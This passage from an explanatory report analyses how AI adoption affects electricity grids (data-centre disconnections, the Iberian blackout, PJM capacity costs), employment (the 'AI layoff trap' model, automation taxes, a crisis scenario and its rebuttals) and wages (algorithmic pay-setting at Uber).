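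For 2024, the evidence favours Savalia's explanation. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reconnection sequence and the counting scheme, and it advises grid operators to allow for such losses when setting up automatic reconnection. The 2026 event is less clear. PJM's preliminary account mentions no series of dips, and the second wave of sites reacted to high voltage, and changing the counting scheme would not have prevented that. Sensitivity may therefore explain more of this event. Savalia's employer has a stake in the question, but the article also recommends that data centres give up counting schemes and pay for tests and new recording equipment.

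### Rules for staying connected

Engineers call the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance "ride-through". PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances, and in 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines for them. Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually replaced voluntary guidance for those generators, and expects the same for data centres.

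On 4 May 2026, eleven weeks before the largest event, NERC issued its *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert listing seven actions. It asked grid companies to do the following, among other things:

- collect each site's backup-power settings, including when it disconnects and how it returns;
- study which faults could cause many sites to leave at once;
- test new sites with the computers running, if possible at voltages 10% above and below normal;
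- install devices that record how sites behave during disturbances.

The alert also asked planners to review reliability again when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from data storage to training AI. This resembles the proposal for autonomy certificates that lapse when an AI agent's environment changes. But grid companies did not have to follow the alert. They had to report their progress by 3 August, with no penalty for inaction. NERC did not address the alert to data centres because its standards did not cover them.

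On 16 July, six days before the data centres disconnected, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. PJM expects minimum ride-through requirements to come only in a later set, in 2027. NERC's draft registration criteria would cover sites that draw at least 20 MW through a connection of 60 kV or more and host at least 1 MW of computing. This would include many sites much smaller than technology companies' giant campuses.

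Texas acted sooner, with regulators approving ride-through rules on 9 July that took effect on 1 August. According to Henry, a draft paper from a NERC working group recommends these rules as the starting point for a national standard, with changes to suit local grids. The Texas rules also cover how sites return to the grid, since thousands of megawatts coming back at once could cause a second disturbance.

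Texas planners also encourage data centres to disclose their settings. Under the guidance, planners who don't know how a site will behave assume that it disconnects whenever the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and does not reconnect. All six dips in Virginia in 2024 would have met that condition. A company that documents better performance gets credit for it in the planners' studies. Savalia says the default is penalising by design, and admits that some existing sites cannot ride through such dips and that some of the necessary design changes will take years.

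### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grid in Virginia had enough margin to absorb the disconnections, but the grid in Spain and Portugal did not. Both countries' mainland networks collapsed in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, summarises the conclusions that a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published on 20 March 2026.

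Voltage is central to this case. Grid operators control it partly through reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Some power stations can do this, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high. The blackout then developed as follows:

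1. From 10:30, the voltage in Spain varied significantly. Later the grid also began to oscillate, with power swinging back and forth between regions. Spanish and French operators followed a shared procedure that damped the oscillations, but it also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage.
2. The voltage had been low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected shunt reactors. They had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.
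3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it. Those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.
4. At 12:33:16, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and a second later another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces.
5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

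Only 24 seconds passed between the loss near Granada and the separation from the rest of Europe, too little time for anyone to switch reactors by hand. Each of the three losses was larger than the one before, whereas in Virginia the second wave was smaller than the first. Yet the mechanism was similar. High voltage caused equipment to disconnect, and the disconnections raised the voltage further.

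Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Power returned throughout Portugal after about 12 hours and in Spain after almost 16.

Automatic protection systems carried out the final steps, but people had decided how those systems would behave and how much margin they would have. This table separates the automatic actions from the human decisions.

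| Part of the failure | What happened automatically | What people had chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind and solar plants | Many kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage | Rules and operating practice allowed this mode |
| Conventional power stations | Their controls did too little to hold the voltage down | The rules required them to follow their target 75% of the time, did not specify how they should respond to sudden changes, and attached no financial consequence to a miss |
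| Shunt reactors | Nothing | Spain relied on manual switching |
| Disconnection of generators | Protection responded to high voltage within moments | Owners chose the settings, and regulators allowed a very small safety margin |
| Emergency disconnection of customers | It worked as planned in both countries but could not stop the collapse | Planners had not designed it for fast rises in voltage |

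The small margin is perhaps the easiest of these choices to criticise. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to operate at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Yet *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (Meyer-Tien) explains that generators could already disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. A power station could therefore disconnect at a voltage the grid operator still considered acceptable.

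Disconnecting customers is the standard emergency response when the frequency falls, because it reduces demand to match supply. But it also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Disconnecting customers was therefore of little use against the rising voltage, and may have made it worse.

The panel found no single root cause, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes "a combination of many interacting factors". Individual parts of the system were also at fault. Some conventional power stations did not follow their reactive-power targets as closely as the rules required, and many protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. The test for an interaction failure is whether correcting those faults alone would have prevented the collapse. The panel's brief excluded any assignment of liability and did not require it to answer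 that question. The panel's 17 recommendations cover voltage control, protection settings and the rules themselves, and it considers the solutions technically feasible today.

### What data centres add to power costs

The 2026 Virginia event lasted minutes and cost other customers little. Rising demand from data centres has a slower effect, which brings the growth of AI, affordable electricity and local jobs into conflict. PJM expects its summer peak demand to rise from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 222,000 MW in 2036, largely because of data centres, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator.

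Wholesale power in PJM's area cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up from $79.57 a year earlier (Utility Dive, 2026). Most of this pays for the electricity itself, and part of the rest pays for capacity, which is a power station's promise to be available in a given year. PJM buys capacity at auction, normally three years ahead, and bases the quantity on its demand forecast. The auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year. In the three auctions since, it has been between $325 and $333, and would have been higher without a temporary cap.

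Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion of the capacity charges from the last four auctions, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total. That figure includes data centres that do not exist yet. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for unbuilt sites that might be running by mid-2027, according to Utility Dive.

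Data centres can cause such a large share of the cost while using a much smaller share of the power, because every seller in the auction receives the same price. Suppose an auction buys 100 units of capacity at $100 each, for a total of $10,000. New data centres then need five more units, and the price rises to $150, so the total becomes 105 × $150 = $15,750. The data centres cause the extra $5,750 but pay only $750. Other customers pay the remaining $5,000, mostly to the owners of power stations that had been willing to supply at the old price.

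A working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania seems to reach a very different conclusion. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine linked 385 data centres to the prices charged by the 42 utilities that serve them. They then estimated what prices would have been without the data centres that opened between 2020 and 2025. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that these centres raised household prices by $1.70 per MWh, about 4% of the total increase over the period. They raised industrial prices by $5.40 per MWh, about 15% of the increase. The effect came from centres that rent space to other businesses. The researchers found no discernible increase from the big technology companies' own sites.

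### Why 46% and 4% can both be right

The two percentages are shares of different totals, for different places and years.

| | Market monitor | Harvard and Pennsylvania paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it measures | Total charges for capacity | Retail prices that utilities charge |
| Where | PJM's area | 42 utilities |
| When | Power years from June 2025 to May 2029 | 2020 to 2025 |
| What it leaves out | Effects on the price of energy and on transmission costs | Most of the charges in the monitor's total, which customers had not yet paid |
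| Result | Data centres account for 46% of the charges | Data centres account for 4% of the increase in household prices |

Capacity made up only 17.1% of PJM's wholesale cost in the first half of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026), and the wholesale cost is only part of a household's bill. The monitor also says that data centres did not cause all of the rise in capacity costs.

The two estimates are easier to compare in dollars. The monitor's figure for capacity was $10.48 per MWh of wholesale power in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the wholesale price. If suppliers passed on the whole amount evenly, a household that uses 1 MWh a month would pay $10.48 more a month, compared with $1.70 more by the working paper's estimate. The monitor's amount is still about six times as large, but that is plausible for a later period in a region that is short of capacity. Slashdot's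 *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article that describes PJM's area as an exception in which data centres have pushed some costs onto households.

The gap may also arise because researchers often estimate the effect of data centres by comparing places that have many with places that have few. If data centres raise a price that everyone in the region pays, bills rise in both kinds of place and the comparison misses the increase. This could have happened in New Jersey, which belongs to PJM. Average bills there rose by between 17% and 20% in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute the increase partly to capacity prices. Yet when the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared utilities' territories, it found no statistically significant effect of data centres on bills. One estimate was an extra $0.35 a month and another was a saving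 of about $2. Tuvel (2026), in *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, sums up the answer as "mostly not yet", which fairly describes the local effect but not necessarily the regional one. The Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate could be too low for the same reason if some of the utilities it compares buy capacity in the same market.

A large new customer can lower electricity prices by using a grid's spare capacity, because much of the grid's cost is fixed and is then spread over more sales. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute, found that a doubling of data-centre capacity reduced household prices by about 4% in the years up to 2024. A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found an increase of 2.1% between 2010 and 2024. The effect probably depends most on whether the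 grid has spare capacity. PJM now has so little that its last two auctions missed their reserve targets, so national averages from before 2025 are a poor guide to how much the next large data centre there will add to its neighbours' bills.

### Who pays

PJM charges the companies that supply electricity, and they recover the money from their customers. State regulators strongly influence how utilities divide their costs between households, factories and data centres. New Jersey buys its power through PJM's markets, so the auction results affect its customers directly. In other states the effect depends more on what the regulator decides.

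Data centres' growth also led to infrastructure costs, which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate at $8.25 billion on four large US grids in 2025. The data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, and most of the rest fell on residents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest* (2026) reported that lower-income and rural households bore a disproportionate share. These findings are also consistent with the Harvard and Pennsylvania paper, because a few billion dollars spread over four grids may add little to the average bill and still be an unfair charge.

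Politicians and companies largely agree in principle that data centres should cover the costs they create. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from those costs. In July, a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52–0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways of making data centres pay, according to HEC Paris. But the companies' promise is voluntary, and the bill would not require regulators to adopt any of the measures they consider.

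Bowring argues that companies cannot keep the promise under PJM's current rules. Data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction at the same price, so a data centre that pays its whole bill still raises everyone else's. The monitor proposes that data centres arrange their own generation, and that PJM hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. In Tinbergen's terms, this would add an instrument, because PJM could then pay a high price to attract new power stations for data centres without raising the price for households.

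At present, other customers pay in advance for capacity that planned data centres may never use, and local opposition has already led to the cancellation of some large projects. Separate auctions would also make the companies that forecast the demand pay for wrong forecasts, which would give them a reason to stop announcing projects they don't expect to build. However, both auctions would draw on the same limited supply of gas turbines, building permits and skilled workers, so high demand in one could still raise costs in the other.

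### Local jobs

Communities often accept data centres because they hope for jobs. *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines US counties from 1995 to 2020. The main difficulty is that companies may choose counties that are already growing, so the paper uses a shift-share method, which broadly means predicting each county's data-centre growth from national trends and the county's earlier characteristics. It finds that data centres increased employment, incomes, the number of businesses and house prices, but also electricity prices.

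That is fairly good evidence of a local benefit, but it mostly predates the giant AI sites, and a county's total employment does not measure permanent employment at data centres. Data centres have few permanent workers for such a large investment. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical data-centre building there employs about 50 people full time, compared with around 1,500 at the height of construction. A county that wants steady construction work must therefore keep approving new buildings, each of which adds to the demand for power.

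Higher electricity prices can also reduce employment elsewhere. A hypothetical factory that draws 10 MW around the clock uses 87,600 MWh a year. If its price rose by the $5.40 per MWh that the Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found for industrial customers, it would pay about $473,000 more a year, roughly the cost of six workers at $80,000 each. The factory might absorb the cost, raise its prices or save energy instead of cutting jobs. But the added cost for nine such factories would exceed the cost of employing the 50 people at the data centre, and some of the factories may be in a different county, whose officials had no say in the decision.

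## Estimating the effects on employment

A data centre may employ only 50 people, but the software it runs can replace workers anywhere. Those workers are also customers, mostly of firms other than their employer. If many firms replace staff at once, all of them may sell less, even though each made a sensible decision. The severity depends on how much spending falls with each job lost, and on how many more jobs are lost as a result of that fall.

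### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how layoffs reduce spending. The model has N identical firms in one sector. People do all the work at first, and each firm then chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Every automated task puts one person out of work. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Number of firms | 10 |
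| α | Share of its tasks that a firm automates | The firm chooses |
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | Saving on each automated task | 0.7 |
| k | How steeply the difficulty of automating rises | 1 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend in the sector | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that displaced workers replace, through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
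| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending that the sector loses for each automated task | 0.35 |

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to hand over. Automating a share α costs a firm an extra kα²/2, averaged over all its tasks. The firms split customers' spending equally, so each firm's revenue depends on how much all of them automate. Compared with a sector without AI, a firm's profit per task changes by

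sα − kα²/2 − ℓ × (average α of all the firms)

When a firm automates one more task, it saves s, pays kα to integrate the AI, and reduces the sector's sales by ℓ. But its own sales fall by only ℓ/N, and its rivals bear the rest. It therefore keeps automating until s = kα + ℓ/N, which gives

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = 0.7 − 0.035 = 0.665

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss:

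α = (s − ℓ)/k = 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35

The firms automate 66.5% of tasks, although 35% would be best for them as a group. At 35%, each firm's profit per task is about 0.061 higher than without AI, but at 66.5% it is only 0.012 higher. Workers also lose, because their average income per task is 0.76 at the lower rate and 0.53 at the higher one. The harm to rivals is an externality that would not appear in any one firm's accounts, where a manager would see a saving of 0.7 on a task and only 0.035 in lost sales.

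Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 35% of tasks, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Two firms would automate 52.5%. With very many firms, the share approaches 70% and the gain in profit disappears.

### Why the firms don't hold back

Every firm in the model knows exactly what will happen, but this knowledge does not improve the outcome. The table gives the change in one firm's profit per task.

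| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.038 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +0.111 | +0.012 |

A firm earns more by automating more in both columns, just as the two employers in the earlier example did better by adopting the shared hiring algorithm. A partial agreement would not last either. If five of the ten firms agreed to maximise their combined profit, they would automate 52.5% and gain 0.021 per task, while the five outsiders would gain 0.036. Each member would do better by leaving. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily check how much of a rival's work AI does, so members could also cheat.

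### What the result depends on

When workers are displaced, the harm depends most on how much of their lost income they replace. Here is the same example with different values of η.

| Lost income replaced | Share the firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit | Profit gain at the firms' choice | Highest possible profit gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 65% | 20% | −0.081 | 0.020 |
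| 30% | 66.5% | 35% | 0.012 | 0.061 |
| 60% | 68% | 50% | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| 80% | 69% | 60% | 0.176 | 0.180 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0.245 | 0.245 |

The share of lost income that displaced workers replace has little effect on the firms' choice, but it changes how much that choice costs them. If workers replace none of their income, AI leaves the firms poorer than they were without it. If workers replace 80%, the firms lose only about 2% of the possible gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses, which suggests that the share is below 100% but doesn't establish that it is near 30%. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the externality would be positive and firms would automate too little. The model covers a single period, so it has to use the same share for the months after a layoff and the years after that.

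Even if owners spent half their profits in the sector, instead of none as assumed, the firms would still automate 63.6% of their tasks, and the joint optimum would remain 35%. The assumption that the firms are identical doesn't matter much either. By the same reasoning, a firm with 40% of the sector's sales would automate 56% of its tasks and one with 1% would automate almost 70%, so most of the excess automation would come from small firms.

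Modelling only one sector is harder to defend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this choice conservative, because real layoffs reduce spending in every sector. But the model also leaves out what other sectors earn from the owners' profits and the payments to AI suppliers, so the error could go in either direction.

Firms in the basic model also produce the same amount however much they automate. When spending falls, prices fall until everything sells, so money is lost but not goods. Since the formula (s − ℓ/N)/k does not include sales, weaker sales never lead to further layoffs. The model therefore describes an externality but not a feedback loop, and cannot by itself support predictions of a downward spiral.

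Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model in five ways, and the excess survives in most cases:

- If AI also raises output, firms automate even more, because each hopes to take customers from its rivals. When all of them do so, these gains cancel out.
- If new firms can enter the sector freely, the excess remains and may grow, since there are more firms to share the loss.
- If wages fall as layoffs rise, automation saves less and starts later, but firms still do too much of it.
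- If owners spend part of their profits in the sector, the excess shrinks. It disappears only in special cases.
- If firms compete on price or quantity in more realistic ways, the excess should persist, although the paper argues this without a formal proof.

### A tax on automation

A policy changes how much a firm automates only if it changes what the firm earns from automating one more task. A universal basic income does not, because it adds the same amount to the firm's sales however much the firm automates. It would help people who lose their jobs, but firms would still automate 66.5% of tasks. A tax on profits also leaves the choice unchanged, since the most profitable decision before tax is still the most profitable after it. Even giving workers all the profits would reduce automation only to 63.6%. Retraining and wage insurance work better because they raise η.

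Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on others. In the example, the tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.315. The firm then automates 0.7 − 0.315 − 0.035 = 0.35 of its tasks, which is the joint optimum. They cite Tinbergen's principle that each separate problem needs its own policy instrument.

The tax benefits owners only if they get the money back. Without a refund, each firm's profit per task would be 0.049 lower than before AI, whereas with no tax it would be 0.012 higher. If the government shared the revenue equally among all workers, and they spent half of it in the sector, firms would gain 0.006, still less than without the tax. The revenue can therefore compensate firms in full or support displaced workers, but not both. Spending it on retraining could ease this conflict over time if more people found good jobs.

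Such a tax would also be difficult to collect, because the authorities would need companies to report which tasks AI had taken over. A tax in only one country might also push automated work abroad. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Tokens would be easier to measure, but to avoid discouraging investment, the proposal would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else, which covers most of the uses that replace employees. In the example, a 10% surcharge would add 0.03 to the cost of an automated task, a tenth of what the layoff model requires.

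### When displaced workers cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) also recommends taxing automation, but for a reason unrelated to firms' sales. In its model, automation lowers some workers' earnings for several years, until they have moved to other occupations. These workers cannot borrow enough against their future income, so they have to cut their spending when they need money most. Firms ignore this when they decide how much to automate.

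The remedy is to slow automation temporarily while people change jobs. When Beraja and Zorzi fitted a fuller version of the model to US data, the best policy increased the time automation takes to reach its halfway point from 16 years to 22. The tax on automation begins at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain welfare equivalent to 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

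The layoff trap arises only when firms compete, but the borrowing problem would exist even with a single firm. If the borrowing problem is the main source of harm, the government could in principle address it directly by supporting people until their income recovers. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that this would cost about $20,000 for the average affected worker, and that the total would far exceed the current budget of a similar US programme for workers displaced by trade.

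Their explanation has better evidence, since studies of people who lose their jobs show that many try to borrow and often cannot keep up their spending. But they fitted the model to wage changes since 1980, a period when automation spread over decades. If AI spreads faster, more people will need support at the same time, and the figures above will be a poor guide to the right tax.

### The 2028 crisis scenario

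The best-known account of a full spiral is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo to investors dated June 2028 and widely known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The investment research firm published it in February 2026 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". It attracted so much attention that Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested it might have contributed to that week's fall in share prices.

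In the scenario, AI becomes good enough to replace many office workers, and companies use the savings to buy more of it. A typical company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. The people it dismissed buy less, so other companies' sales fall. Those companies protect their profits by replacing more staff with AI, and the cycle repeats. The layoff model doesn't include this effect of falling sales on layoffs.

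In this scenario, displaced workers also push down pay in the jobs they move into. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Software companies then default on their loans, which hurts the life insurers that hold the debt. Lenders also begin to doubt mortgages that were safe when they made them. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the US stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. The government is still debating payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing.

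### The replies

*2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a response from the large trading firm Citadel Securities, disputes nearly every step. It argues that new technologies spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off, because reorganising a company is expensive and the most profitable uses come first. At the time, surveys found little change in the share of people who used AI at work every day, and job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. These were reasonable grounds for doubting an immediate collapse, but data from February 2026 can't show when adoption will level off.

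The firm also expects the cost of computing to slow automation. If companies try to automate everything at once, computing becomes scarce and expensive, and people become cheaper again for some tasks. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, a follow-up from the same firm, Flight (2026) adds that computing needs rise with the square of a task's complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times as much computing. This effect seems real but temporary, since high prices also encourage suppliers to build more data centres. A delay would still be valuable if it gave displaced workers time to find other jobs.

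Falling prices are another reason to doubt the scenario. If AI makes goods cheaper, even people who now earn less can buy more with each dollar. This helps with groceries but not with debts, because a mortgage payment stays the same when prices fall. The scenario's financial crisis could therefore happen even if living costs fell.

Citadel Securities' argument about investment rests partly on accounting. Everything an economy produces counts as somebody's spending, whether on consumption, investment, government services or net exports, so output can't keep rising while total spending collapses. This is a good objection to the early part of the scenario, in which output booms but supposedly never reaches the wider economy, but a weaker one to the later part, in which output itself falls. The argument also doesn't establish who benefits, since total spending can hold up because companies are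 building data centres, even while the people they replaced are much worse off.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas calculates how far workers' incomes would have to fall for the economy to shrink. The example starts with an output of 100, of which workers receive 60% and owners 40%. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. People also buy 38 units of goods regardless of their income. The average share of extra income spent is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100.

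Now AI cuts the workers' share to 5%. The average share of income spent falls to 0.235. Lower prices raise the fixed purchases only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output therefore falls to 40/(1 − 0.235) = 52. To keep output at 100, the fixed purchases would have to double, to 76.5. This version leaves out investment; in one that includes it, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to over 50% to make up for the lost consumption.

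Imas nevertheless concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, because workers' share of income is unlikely to fall far enough or fast enough, wealthy people keep finding new things to buy, and governments would probably act before output fell. Imas expects weak demand to slow growth instead, and would rather give citizens a stake in a national investment fund than tax AI companies, since a tax might discourage innovation.

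Much of the disagreement is therefore about how governments will respond. Imas and Citadel Securities expect them to act in time, while CitriniResearch expects them to argue until it is too late. History gives some support to a milder version of the pessimists' case, in which workers do badly for decades but demand does not collapse. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person rose but wages stagnated.

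### A rough estimate of the loop

Whether layoffs could become self-sustaining depends on the loop's gain, which here is the number of further jobs lost for each job that AI replaces. For a rough estimate, suppose a displaced worker earned $100,000 a year, replaces 30% of that income, and would have spent 90% of the lost income. The worker's spending then falls by $63,000 a year.

Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of US output, which implies an output of about $32.5 trillion. Official figures for November 2026 imply that about 166 million people are employed, so each job corresponds to roughly $196,000 of output. If firms cut staff in proportion to lost sales, the gain is 63/196, or about 0.32. A hundred layoffs would then lead to 32 more, then 10, then 3, and so on, for a total of about 147.

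On these assumptions, the loop makes layoffs noticeably worse but then dies out. It would keep growing only if firms cut more than three jobs for every $196,000 of lost sales, or if other people also cut their spending by a total of about $133,000 for each worker laid off. Fear of losing their own jobs could make people save more, and a wave of loan defaults could have a similar effect, so a gain above 1 is not impossible. But the estimate leaves out what owners and AI suppliers do with the money that used to pay the worker. If they spent most of it, the gain could be close to zero.

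### The labour market in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Yet *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million.

Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which includes everyone working or looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by about 1 million over the same year. The number of people in work hardly changed. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, points to an ageing workforce and lower immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the weak hiring with high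 interest rates and inflation. Some workers displaced by AI may also have stopped looking for work, and the unemployment rate would not include them.

In the CitriniResearch scenario, employers have fewer than 5.5 million vacancies in October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each, which implies roughly 9 million unemployed. The actual number a month later was about 2 million lower. Events are moving more slowly than in the scenario, but this does not refute it, because its worst job losses come in 2027.

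There is better evidence that AI has displaced particular groups. Irwin and colleagues cite research in which early-career workers did worse in jobs exposed to AI, while experienced workers did not. Some employers have also attributed large layoffs to AI. The payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and that AI was a main reason in over half of cases. These explanations deserve some suspicion, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI.

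Even if AI caused all 100,000 of those layoffs, and every worker had earned $180,000 and replaced none of it, the lost income would be $18 billion a year, or about 0.08% of US consumer spending. AI investment is about 36 times the lost income, and Rainey credits that investment with helping manufacturers add jobs in November.

The evidence therefore does not show the demand loop operating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for an industry where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits. They wrote in March 2026 that displacement had not reached the necessary scale, and there is no sign in the November figures that it has since. The loop is most likely to appear in industries with many competing firms and capable AI, such as customer support and software services.

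Re-employment is the largest gap in the evidence. The monthly jobs figures don't record whether AI took over a lost job, or what the worker earns now. A government could find out by linking companies' reports of AI use to tax records and tracking laid-off workers' earnings for several years. If those workers replaced 80% of their income, the layoff trap would cost firms very little, but at 30% it would wipe out most of the firms' potential gains from AI.

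## Estimating the effects on wages

Delegation can lower wages in two ways. An employer can let software set each person's pay, or it can automate the work, which can reduce the number of people employers want to hire. These problems need different remedies. A law on pay-setting could stop employers from using software to pay two people differently for the same job, but it would not restore demand for the work, which would need separate support.

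### How a pay-setting system works

In most workplaces, no single program sets pay. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes a chain of connected systems. Timekeeping and monitoring tools record events such as clock-ins and breaks. Payroll software combines these records and applies rules that change the hours paid, deduct time or decide who qualifies for a bonus. If one rule deducts a 30-minute lunch break from every shift, a nurse on £20 an hour who works through lunch loses £10, and the payslip shows only the reduced hours.

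App-based platforms delegate more of the decision. Uber used to pay its British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The system uses the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the probability that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

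Uber's exact objective isn't public either, but an invented example shows what a platform could do if it maximised profit. A passenger will pay £20 for a trip, and the platform loses the trip if the driver refuses it. The system has tried different offers on two drivers and recorded how often each accepts.

| Offer to the driver | Driver A accepts | Driver B accepts | Average profit with A | Average profit with B |
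| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £10 | 90% | 10% | £9.00 | £1.00 |
| £12 | 95% | 55% | £7.60 | £4.40 |
| £14 | 98% | 82% | £5.88 | £4.92 |

If the platform must pay both drivers the same, £12 is its best offer, with an average profit of £6.00. If it can treat them differently, it offers A £10 and B £14 and earns £6.96. A's past answers are enough for the system to set the lower offer, even without data showing that A has rent to pay on Friday.

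It is uncertain whether Uber looks for the lowest offer each driver will accept. In February 2024 its chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based on their preferences and behaviour. This establishes only that a driver's behaviour can affect which offers the driver sees.

### What Uber drivers' records show

The best evidence on Uber's system comes from the drivers' own data. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had exercised their legal right to a copy of their personal data, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford, chose what to measure after a workshop with 15 drivers, then matched payments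 to trips by timestamp.

Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. The figures below are adjusted for inflation but leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
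| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The gap between the two rows suggests that most of the loss came from waiting. Dividing the lower figure by the higher one gives the share of logged-in time that was paid, which fell from about 60% to 53%. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay on the tribunal's definition would have fallen by about 70p an hour instead of £3.14. Drivers at the workshop blamed longer waits on an influx of new drivers, which could have happened under the old pricing too. But Uber has little reason to prevent such an influx, because waiting drivers help passengers get a car quickly and cost Uber almost nothing, while the drivers bear the lost earnings.

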